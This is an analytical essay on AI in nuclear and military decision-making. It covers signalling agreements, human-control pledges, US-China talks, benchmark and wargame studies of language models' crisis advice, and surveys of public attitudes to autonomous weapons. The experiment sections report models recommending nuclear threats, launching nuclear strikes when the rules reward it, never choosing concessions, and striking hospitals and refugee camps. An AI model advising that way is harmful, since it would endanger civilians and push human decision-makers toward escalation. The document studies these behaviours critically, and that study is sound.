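Fear may be a stronger reason to automate than ambition. Horowitz (2026) argues that states are less likely to integrate AI in dangerous ways the more confident they are in their second-strike forces, those able to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Qi warns that AI-assisted reconnaissance could help a stronger state find a weaker one's missiles, forcing the weaker state to choose between launching them early and risking their loss. A cautious doctrine does not protect a state from that pressure, and a promise to wait until the other side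 strikes first may even add to it.

### Shared signals instead of shared ethics

Many strategists think rivals can avoid an unwanted war without agreeing about ethics, provided they recognise the same signals and limits. The United States and the Soviet Union had deep disagreements in 1972, but they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required their navies not to simulate attacks on each other's ships and to give notice of dangerous exercises. A similar agreement for autonomous craft could set minimum distances and a signal that a vessel is out of control, without settling whether a machine may ever select a target.

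The missile example shows how much a good signal could help. Suppose the rivals agree that a state dispersing its missiles as a precaution will leave half of them in garages with the roofs open to satellites. (The 1991 START treaty let each side ask the other to open garage roofs, though the purpose was to count missiles.) An attacker would rarely want to leave half its missiles exposed. If the rival opens the roofs in 80 per cent of precautionary dispersals but only 10 per cent of dispersals before an attack, the chance of attack when the roofs are open is about 2 per cent.

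If the roofs stay shut, however, the chance rises to about 42 per cent. Agreeing on a signal makes its absence more alarming, so a jammed roof or a cloudy day could raise a system's estimate to that level when it would otherwise have been 14 per cent. The states would need a way to explain a missing signal, which is one reason to combine the agreement with a hotline.

A more basic difficulty is that some states benefit from ambiguity. Russia and Pakistan want their enemies to worry about where the nuclear threshold lies, and a signal that reliably meant "no attack is coming" would weaken that threat. Both might accept signals that rule out accidents but refuse ones that reveal their intentions. Even this requires some shared values, because each side must care more about preventing an accidental war than about exploiting the other's fear of one.

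In May 2026 Washington and Beijing both endorsed a relationship of "strategic stability", but Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, concludes from the two governments' accounts that they meant different things by it. For China the phrase concerns politics and economics as much as the military balance, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. Software built to treat the phrase as a promise about missiles would be relying on an agreement that may not exist.

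### Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) values the statement partly because it showed major powers could agree on the subject at all. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that, as far as was known, President Trump had not rescinded the statement.

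*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan have all said in some form that humans will remain in control of these decisions. The other two nuclear-armed states are North Korea and Israel, which has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons.

These pledges cover little more than the final decision. A president might have ten minutes to respond to an apparent attack, while software estimates a 49 per cent chance that the attack is real and lists three options, all strikes. If the president picks one, a human has still made the decision. Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions or on ways to hold each other to account. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear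 War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons distracts from more realistic dangers.

In late 2025, more than 100 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Their votes don't necessarily contradict their pledges, since a government can promise that a human will decide on a launch and still want AI to process its early-warning data.

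### Talks between Washington and Beijing in 2026

At their September summit in Washington, the US and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold the next round of their AI dialogue in November. Their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as light on details.

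Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. He also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should start without a human (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026).

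If the agreement covers every military decision, a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles might break it, unless switching the gun on counts as human involvement. If it covers only major operations, a drone could choose whom to kill once a general had ordered the offensive. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

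### From pledges to procedures

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wants working-level experts to discuss AI in nuclear operations. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University would extend the Biden-Xi consensus to other nuclear powers and add detailed methods for assessing and controlling risks, but considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. Kimball proposes regular reports, independent audits and automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation.

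Other proposals are more limited. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) favour a modest exchange of technical practice, with technical experts in both delegations, over anything resembling an arms-control negotiation. Qi's proposed channel for explaining AI accidents is similarly modest, since it would be used only to establish whether an anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading.

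A legal ban on automated nuclear launch would be harder to enforce. Schwartz and Horowitz support one but think compliance would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to verify, because no state would share its launch system's source code. They suggest that each member also write the ban into domestic law, which would at least make cheating riskier for its own officials.

Outsiders can't confirm that a human controls a launch system, or that the software hasn't changed since the state last gave assurances about it. They also can't tell whether a leader who gives the order has weighed the evidence or just accepted a recommendation. Nobody can test a promise of no first use before the crisis in which a state might break it. Outsiders can partly check a declared habit, such as dispersing missiles only as a precaution, because satellites can record it over the years, though a state planning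 an attack could imitate it.

A hotline is easier to test, since either side can call it in calm periods, but a successful test doesn't prove that anyone will answer in a crisis. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined the call.

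## What experiments show about language models in conflict

Pakistani and Indian generals would want different advice in the same crisis because their countries' nuclear doctrines differ. A language model might give each side advice that fits its doctrine, since both doctrines are public and models learn from public text. It might instead have a bias from training, such as recommending force more readily to some countries than to others. Or it might be unstable, advising restraint and then, five minutes later, a nuclear warning.

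Experimenters can separate these possibilities by changing one thing at a time, such as the country's name. If the advice shifts as the two countries' doctrines would suggest, the model is probably drawing on doctrine. A shift that no doctrine explains looks more like bias. Experimenters also have to ask the same question several times, because a difference between countries means little if the model's answers vary as much when nothing has changed.

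Two wargame studies from 2024 raised concerns about how language models behave in crises. Rivera and colleagues had one model at a time play all eight nations in an invented world for 14 simulated days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) recounts that all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and occasionally as far as nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario altered their choices. The models in both studies are now obsolete. Neither study could test nuclear doctrine, because Rivera's nations were invented and Lamparth's game had no nuclear options.

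### 380,000 answers about nuclear policy

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark uses real countries. Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, built it from 151 short scenarios. Escalation in a crisis is the subject of 76, and the other 75 are split equally among arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how to stop another state from building them. Two specialists in international relations based the scenarios on academic studies of past crises and removed details that would identify any particular crisis.

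Each scenario has a blank for the state that needs advice. Filling in the blanks and adding sentences, some of which raise the stakes, produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to pick one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear weapons. The researchers shuffled the options on every run so that a habit of picking the first one would not look like a preference for a particular action.

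This benchmark measures how often a model picks a nuclear option and how consistently it answers. Unlike ARMOR 2025, it has no answer key. The table gives the results for the escalation scenarios.

| Model | Nuclear threat or use | Nuclear use alone | Prompts on which all five runs agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8.3% | 0.7% | 49% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.7% | 0.7% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 47% |
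| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.2% | 1.9% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 47% |
| Qwen3 235B | 15.5% | 0.9% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 20.3% | 0.8% | 25% |
| GLM 4.7 | 22.9% | 1.0% | 31% |

Nearly all the nuclear answers were threats. The developer's nationality does not explain the ranking, because GLM and DeepSeek are Chinese, but so is ERNIE, the most restrained of the eight models.

A model's caution in a crisis also did little to predict its other advice, so a buyer who tested it only on escalation would not learn how it advises on arms control or nuclear proliferation. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. All eight models advised states such as Japan, Ukraine and Iran against building nuclear weapons about 99 per cent of the time or more.

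### Asking the same question five times

All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On 11 per cent, the same model recommended no escalation at all in some runs and a nuclear threat or strike in others.

The same percentage in the table can therefore describe different behaviour. One model with a nuclear rate of 20 per cent might recommend a nuclear option every time in 20 crises out of 100 and never in the other 80, while another might recommend one on a fifth of its runs in every crisis. An officer could learn which crises lead the first model to recommend a nuclear option. An officer who asked the second model five times about any crisis would have about a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^5) of seeing at least one nuclear recommendation. DeepSeek is closer to the second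 model, since 78 per cent of its nuclear answers came from prompts that also produced a non-nuclear answer on another run.

Some of the variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Jensen and colleagues set it to 1, which leaves plenty of room for chance. An army could get much more repeatable advice by setting it near zero, but the officer would then see one answer and not learn that the model had been close to giving another. Repeatable advice isn't necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

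The benchmark has no human answers, so nobody knows whether people would be more consistent than the models. A colonel who faced the same crisis five times might also make different decisions.

### Does the advice follow doctrine?

The models' choices differed greatly depending on which state they were advising. The next table shows how often they chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons for each of the nine nuclear-armed states.

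| State advised | Average of the eight models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 31.1% | 13.8% and 55.0% |
| Pakistan | 19.9% | 8.9% and 34.6% |
| Russia | 16.9% | 10.8% and 28.1% |
| France | 16.8% | 9.0% and 26.6% |
| United Kingdom | 13.8% | 8.5% and 22.4% |
| China | 12.3% | 6.4% and 19.6% |
| India | 11.2% | 6.0% and 16.3% |
| Israel | 11.2% | 7.1% and 18.0% |
| United States | 9.6% | 5.5% and 12.6% |

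Parts of this ranking match the countries' published doctrines. All eight models chose nuclear options more often for Pakistan, which threatens early nuclear use, than for India, which promises not to use nuclear weapons first. All eight also chose them more often for Russia than for China, though Llama's gap was only 0.1 percentage points. In a smaller follow-up, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned its no-first-use policy, so the models had evidently learned at least some doctrine.

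The United States has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first, so a ranking by doctrine would put it above China and India, but seven of the eight models put it below both. This could be because the United States has the strongest conventional forces and seldom needs a nuclear threat, or because the models' training text describes American leaders as responsible and North Korean ones as reckless. Either explanation could account for the same percentages.

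Jensen and colleagues don't call the differences between countries bias, because bias is a departure from a neutral standard and nobody has established how often a good adviser would recommend a nuclear threat to North Korea or to France. Equal rates would not be neutral, because they would ignore real differences in doctrine, forces and geography. The researchers did not collect experts' answers as a standard because experts disagree sharply, so a useful standard would need people from many backgrounds. They also acknowledge that their two scenario writers may have brought their own national viewpoint. Every prompt was in English.

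### Why an earlier test put America near the top

A year earlier, the same team had found what looks like the reverse. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, which came to about 66,000 questions once countries were filled in. When the only choice was whether to use force, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smaller Llama 3.1 model recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, Russia or India. The pattern largely held when the researchers kept only the scenarios that all five countries shared.

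The two results can both be right because the questions differ. The 2025 escalation scenarios covered attacks, blockades, clashes and declarations of war, while the 2026 country figures include only nuclear answers. A model might advise the United States to send an aircraft carrier and North Korea to issue a nuclear warning, since each would be using the force it has. Its advice to the United States would then look more hawkish in the first test and less hawkish in the second.

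The contrast is also narrower than it first appears, because the United Kingdom still ranks slightly above China in the nuclear benchmark. The main changes are that the United States has dropped to the bottom and Russia has moved up.

Newer models may also behave differently from older ones, as no model version appears in both studies. Jensen and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 2025 pattern arose because the models had picked up associations with types of government from their training text. Researchers could narrow down the explanations with little effort by running the newer models on the older scenarios and counting the conventional and nuclear answers separately for each country.

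In 2025 the team wrote of "country-specific biases". It later refused to use the word "bias", which is better reasoned, at least for strategy, because two states may deserve different advice. International law gives researchers a firmer standard for judging bias, because the same act on the same facts should get the same legal analysis whoever commits it.

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) applied that standard to seven models. The researchers wrote 61 accounts of war crimes, aggression and similar violations, and had each model analyse every account twice, with the attacker and the victim swapped. Another AI model scored how unequally the two answers treated the countries, from 0 to 15. Some inequality appeared even for invented countries and for peaceful pairs such as France and Germany, so the researchers used those scores as a baseline. For pairs in conflict or tension,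 every model scored between 0.5 and 2.1 points above that baseline. Some models refused the task, or disputed the facts, for only one of the two countries.

This is better evidence of bias than either of the other benchmarks offers, but it concerns how models describe and judge a war, not what they advise people to do in one. Such descriptions could still influence human advice, since an officer who reads that one side carried out a "security operation" and the other an "invasion" may be more willing to recommend force against the second.

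### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Simulated games can show how a model responds to an opponent, which a single question can't. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the superpowers of the early Cold War. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. On every turn, each side announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from its announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved.

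At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident. The opponent reduced its level of force after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves.

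The models never chose any of the eight concessions available, even when they were losing badly. The mildest option they chose, returning to the starting position, made up 6.9 per cent of their choices. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to concede.

The game's rules may offer a simpler explanation. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. A side therefore lost territory by conceding and gained it by launching a nuclear strike on an opponent that was fighting conventionally. Human players might also have fought on under these rules, but none took part. Real leaders also have reasons to avoid nuclear war that a territory score doesn't include, such as the survival of their own families.

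GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons much more often when games had a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and won none of its matches against the other two models. When the scenario set a final turn, it used them in every game and won six of its eight matches. Its opponents had come to predict restraint, and Gemini did so twice just before GPT-5.2's largest attacks.

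A safety test without a deadline would therefore have been misleading about this model. It is unclear how misleading, because the scenarios with deadlines also described different stakes, and there were only 21 games. Still, real crises often have deadlines, and an adviser that loses its restraint as one approaches would be dangerous under any of the doctrines.

### English, Japanese and a launch that always wins

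*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of a prompt affects a model's advice. Nine models advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a board game about a scarce resource. Alpha had nuclear weapons and its opponent did not, so a launch guaranteed victory with no retaliation. The prompt said that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and it mentioned neither civilians nor ethics. Alpha was losing in one version, level in another, and far ahead with no need to launch in the third. Each model played each version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

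When Alpha was winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in no Japanese runs. When the sides were level, it launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. The gap was much smaller when Alpha was losing, at 97 per cent in English and 90 per cent in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese than in English when Alpha was ahead, at 13 per cent against 53 per cent, but it launched every time in French and Portuguese. Language made little difference to five other models, which launched in most runs in every language.

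A second experiment kept the question in English and varied the language of the reasoning. Sonnet launched 93 per cent of the time when instructed to reason in English and 37 per cent of the time when instructed to reason in Japanese. Without either instruction, the rate had been 40 per cent, so the instruction to reason in English more than doubled it.

Touchent suggests that Japanese text about nuclear weapons contains many words for their victims, which may steer a model reasoning in Japanese towards human suffering. The Japanese answers did use more moral language, but the Japanese name for Hiroshima appeared only once in more than 8,600 recorded explanations, so any such influence is indirect. Another Claude model translated the prompts, which may also have introduced differences. Gemini also changed, which makes the translation less likely to be the whole explanation.

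This does not mean that a model adopted Japanese policy, since the country in the game was still Alpha. But if American and Japanese staff officers gave the same model the same crisis, each in their own language, they might get different recommendations and mistake the difference for a disagreement between their governments.

### One model, three reputations

Three of these studies included GPT-5.2, and each gives a different impression of the model.

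| Study | What escalation led to | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark | Nothing, as the question ended with the answer | Under 0.01% of escalation answers |
| Payne, no deadline | More territory, with a risk of retaliation | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | The same, with defeat possible on the final turn | Every game |
| Touchent, English prompts | Certain victory with no retaliation | Every run |

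The rows count different things, since a game gives a model many chances to use a weapon and a single question gives it one. That can't explain the whole range, because Touchent's model also made only one decision. More likely, GPT-5.2 responded to what each exercise rewarded. It launched when doing so won the game without penalty, and almost never launched when nothing was at stake.

The goal and the rules in a prompt can matter more than the choice of model, so it would be a mistake to average the four rows into an estimate of how dangerous the model is. Two ministries that bought the same software might get very different behavior from it if one tells it to "win" and the other tells it to keep a war from spreading.

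### Reducing escalation with a few words

If wording can make a model more aggressive, it should also be able to restrain one. Elbaum and Panter tested this in a version of Rivera's eight-nation wargame, using Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training. They ran the game ten times for each change and scored every action, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

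Lowering the temperature from 1 to almost zero cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Telling the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76. A more balanced instruction, to weigh its objectives against the risk of provoking others, cut it by 28 per cent. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 per cent, so telling the model to think about escalation worked much better than giving it information on the subject.

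Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but testing one small model in one kind of game is weak support for that conclusion. Their instruction also eliminated nuclear attacks, but these were already rare, at 0.08 per nation per game, or about six across all ten games. Even with the best instruction, the nations ended the fortnight at a higher level of conflict than they started.

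A lower score does not always mean better advice, either. The experiment did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a nation that gave in to every demand could have received a very low score.

Adding sentences to a prompt can also make some models give nuclear answers more often. In the nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues told the models in some prompts that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. DeepSeek's rate of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points, and the rates for GPT-5.2 and GLM rose by about 4. The other five models showed no clear change. A frightened officer might type such a sentence without meaning to influence the model's answer.

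### The same war in three regions

Drinkall also used the 90 simulated crises to test whether location affects the models' choices. Six unnamed nations fought an air war in which only the location changed, between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Each of the three models played ten games in each region, choosing from a list of actions that included strikes on military sites, civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps, and dual-use sites such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians.

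Whether civilian targets were struck depended more on the model than on the region. Llama 3.1 struck at least one in 67 per cent of its games, GPT-4o in about a third, and Gemini 2.5 in 17 per cent. There was no clear difference between regions, but with only ten games for each model in each region, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

The number of strikes on dual-use targets varied by region. Compared with the South China Sea, Gemini 2.5 chose 1.8 times as many in the Middle East, and Llama 3.1 chose about 1.5 times as many in Eastern Europe. The models may have learned from news reports that wars in some places involve attacks on power stations. The difference may also reflect a reasonable inference that a war at sea offers fewer bridges and railways to bomb. As with the advice to North Korea, an unequal result isn't enough to establish bias.

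Expected civilian harm also rose during the games, from an average of 16.5 deaths per civilian or dual-use strike in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A single-question test could not have shown this increase. The casualty figures are rough because the estimate for each type of target averages only three historical attacks.

Civilian strikes were a small share of the 252 actions possible in a game, in which six nations could each take up to three actions on each of 14 turns. Even Llama averaged fewer than four civilian strikes. They are troubling because the list described the targets openly, so a model that chose "refugee camp" had not mistaken it for a military target. Real targeting errors more often begin with a blurred image or an old map, which the experiment did not include.

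### What would show how models affect real commanders

Commanders are more likely to read a summary drafted by software, question some of it, and discuss a few possible plans with their staff than to ask a machine to pick one of five options. The model may influence their decision through which plan it lists first or which fact it leaves out, and none of these experiments measured that.

Fixed lists of options also exclude much of what a good adviser would suggest. In a real crisis, the best advice might be to call the other side's headquarters or to wait twenty minutes for another satellite pass. When Jensen and colleagues let the models reject every option on a sample of prompts, the models did so in 19 per cent of the escalation answers and in 14 of the 24 arms control answers. All 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which the original list had not allowed.

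An army would add instructions, classified documents, its own doctrine and perhaps further training to a model before using it, any of which might remove a tendency found in these studies or create a new one. The companies whose models were tested have also released stronger ones since.

A randomised trial with serving officers would come much closer to an answer. Officers from several countries would work through the same crises in their own languages, some without AI, some with an AI system as supplied, and some with that system after their own armed forces had added their doctrine. The experimenters would record both the officers' decisions and the software's recommendations. They would run the software many times on each crisis, varying the deadline and the name of the country. Officers from each state would judge the advice given to their own side, so that no single country's specialists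 would decide what counts as good advice for all of them.

The results could then distinguish the three explanations. The system would be following doctrine if its advice stayed within the range of choices made by a state's own unaided officers and changed when the experimenters gave it a different doctrine. It would be biased if its advice for one country kept departing from those officers' choices in the same direction, however the question was worded. It would be too unstable for either description if its advice varied as much between repeated runs as between countries. If the officers made the same decisions with and without the system, its tendencies might not matter much.

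Such a trial would be expensive because it would need many officers. Suppose 10 per cent of unaided officers threaten nuclear force in a given crisis. The experimenters would need about 200 officers in each group, or 600 for each country, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 20 per cent at the usual level of statistical significance. They would need fewer if each officer worked through several crises. Governments would be reluctant to lend their real doctrine to an international study, but each could run the trial privately and publish only how far the software had shifted its officers' decisions. The officers would still know that the crises were simulated, so they might decide differently in a real one.

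## Whether countries really hold different values about force

An AI adviser that recommends nuclear threats more often when advising Pakistan than when advising India may be reflecting a real difference between the two governments, though not necessarily a difference in values. A government that fears invasion and one protected by oceans could care equally about enemy civilians and still want different weapons, military orders and treaties.

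An observer could easily mistake a difference in circumstances for a difference in values. Suppose officers in country A would accept 10 civilian deaths to destroy a certain headquarters in a distant war, and 40 if the enemy were shelling their own cities. Officers in country B would accept 20 and 80 in the same two situations. The enemy is now shelling A's cities, while B is fighting overseas. An observer who sees A accept 40 deaths and B accept 20 concludes that A cares less about civilians, but in the same circumstances A would accept half as many deaths as B.

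Two countries hold different values about force if they would still choose differently when facing the same facts. They may also disagree about the facts, such as whether software makes fewer mistakes than a tired gunner. The distinction matters to negotiators because better security or better test data might reduce a disagreement about threats or facts, but would do little to resolve a disagreement over whether a machine may choose whom to kill.

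### Nine publics and six uses of AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The table gives the average ratings, with the most supportive country first.

| Country | Finding supply routes in satellite images | Recommending evacuation routes | Controlling drones that disrupt communications | Identifying targets for air strikes | Suggesting attacks during combat | Destroying enemy units without human intervention |
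|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.50 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.33 | 5.36 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.20 | 5.21 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.10 | 5.14 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.06 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| United States | 5.22 | 5.15 | 4.99 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 5.10 | 4.91 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
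| Finland | 5.04 | 5.02 | 4.98 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |

The publics of all nine countries are most hesitant about fully autonomous lethal force, though to different degrees. It ranks last everywhere, but scores below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain.

Only about 5 per cent of the variation in support is between countries, and the rest is among people in the same country. China and Britain are almost as far apart as any pair in the table, yet a randomly chosen British respondent would rate the fully autonomous system higher than a randomly chosen Chinese respondent roughly a third of the time.

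The averages are approximate, because people in different countries may use a seven-point scale differently. In France 28.5 per cent of respondents said they could not assess the uses at all, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. People who object to lethal autonomy on principle were more likely to give no ratings, so the French figures may overstate French support.

In all nine countries surveyed, most people also agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, with average ratings from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany. Spaniards averaged 6.09 on that statement, yet they gave an average of 4.87 to a system that destroys enemy units with no human involved. Perhaps they pictured a gun shooting down missiles, since the question described a "defence system", or perhaps people endorse a principle more readily than they apply it. Either way, quoting only their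 agreement with the principle would overstate how firmly the public rejects such weapons.

### Optimism about AI and fear of neighbours

The best predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society. With other attitudes held constant, each extra point on the benefits scale went with 0.45 points more support for military AI, while each extra point of hawkishness (willingness to see military force as necessary) went with 0.17 points more. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy had no clear link with support for the six uses taken together, though it went with lower ratings for the fully autonomous system.

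The country averages show the same pattern. Across the nine countries, support for military AI rises with belief in AI's benefits (a correlation of about 0.86) but is uncorrelated with hawkishness (about 0). The British are the second most hawkish public in the survey and the least supportive of military AI. Italians are the least hawkish, yet they are slightly more supportive of military AI than Americans are. Nine countries are too few to settle much, but the averages suggest that some of what looks like a national attitude to force is an attitude to technology. Whether AI will help governments manage a crisis is largely a factual question, and a few spectacular failures could change people's minds about it.

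Threats explain less of the variation in support than one might expect. Finland and Taiwan both neighbor a larger power they have reason to fear, but Finns rated the fully autonomous system 4.22 and the Taiwanese rated it 5.06, slightly higher than the Chinese did. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, distrust of Russia went with higher support, but only slightly: each one-point drop in trust went with about 0.05 points more support.

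People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had predicted. Respondents may reason that if AI is dangerous, their own army should have it before a rival does, or they may simply regard AI as powerful for good and ill. People with more confidence in the international order were also more supportive. This one result goes against the threat explanation, under which feeling insecure should have increased support.

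### Publics and their governments

If governments simply expressed their citizens' values, the countries most accepting of autonomous weapons would be the ones resisting a treaty. A 2018 poll partly fits this pattern. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* reports that Indians were the most supportive of autonomous weapons, with 50 per cent in favour and 37 per cent opposed, while Israelis were evenly split, with 41 per cent on each side. The Indian and Israeli governments have both resisted binding rules.

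Brazil does not fit this pattern. In the same poll, 36 per cent of Brazilians supported autonomous weapons and 46 per cent opposed them, compared with 24 and 52 per cent of Americans. Yet Brazil was one of the seven states that proposed negotiating a protocol in October 2026, and the United States helped to block one. Brazil may want to limit weapons that richer armies will get first, which would explain its position better than public opinion does. Britain also fits poorly, because its public is the most reluctant of the nine, yet some of its officials have considered dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets.

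Opposition had hardly changed when Ipsos asked again in December 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports that 62 per cent were opposed and 21 per cent in support across 28 countries. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch co-founded, commissioned that poll. People might have been more permissive in 2026 because of the war in Ukraine and three years of using chatbots, but the questions were also different. The 2018 question described weapons that independently select and attack targets in war, while the 2026 question described "an AI-controlled defence system", which sounds much more protective.

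### Errors, enemies and civilian deaths

Experiments avoid some of these problems by changing one detail of a story and comparing the answers. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, did this in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what they told respondents about the risk of misidentifying targets, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

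Information about targeting risks affected opinion in similar ways in all four countries, while the type of enemy made no significant difference. If the four publics had deeply different ideas about wrongful attacks, one would expect this information to matter much more in some countries than in others. The countries did differ in their starting level of support, which was highest among Chinese respondents, and the nine-country survey suggests that optimism about AI may account for part of that difference.

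Earlier work on nuclear weapons found a similar combination. Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022), in *Kettles of Hawks*, gave Americans, Britons, French people and Israelis scenarios in which their country could use nuclear weapons or target civilians. Israelis were the most willing to do so and the British the least, while Americans and the French were about equally willing. But all four publics followed the same reasoning. A majority or near-majority would support a nuclear strike when it was more effective than a conventional one, and support fell as civilian deaths rose.

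Absolute prohibitions had little influence on opinion in any of the four countries, which weakens the case for expecting a moral red line to hold because the public believes in it. Dill and colleagues also found that a preference for compatriots over foreign civilians and a desire for retribution helped explain why individuals differed. Both are values that an attack on one's own country would presumably bring out. A public's response to a threat may therefore reveal values it already held but had no reason to express.

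### What scholars and officers would accept

Specialists' answers matter more than the public's, because members of the public don't plan air strikes. *Unreliable protection* found that scholars and officers did not agree on how many civilian deaths are acceptable. The figures are in Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime*.

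Participants read about two attacks, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a fairly small air base, and were told that any less harmful method would fail to achieve the same result. They could say that no civilian deaths were acceptable, say that almost any number was acceptable, or name the highest number they would accept.

| Target | Group | Median deaths accepted | Range of the middle half of answers |
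|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 |
| Headquarters | Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 |
| Headquarters | American public | 47.5 | 10 to 100 |
| Air base | Academics | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Air base | Officers | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| Air base | American public | 40 | 12 to 100 |

Scholars of the ethics and law of war disagreed widely about the headquarters, with even the middle half of their answers spanning a tenfold range. A few very large answers pulled the officers' average for the same target up to 11,448.

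Answers differed by nationality but not by professional background. Lawyers and philosophers gave similar answers, as did officers with and without combat experience. But American academics and officers named higher numbers than their counterparts elsewhere, and agreed less among themselves. Statman and colleagues measured disagreement by dividing the width of the middle half of the answers by the median, and counted 1 or less as reasonable agreement. For the headquarters, academics from outside the United States were closest to that threshold, at 1.15, and American officers were furthest from it, at 5.43. Part of the disagreement may be psychological, because people distinguish less finely between large numbers.

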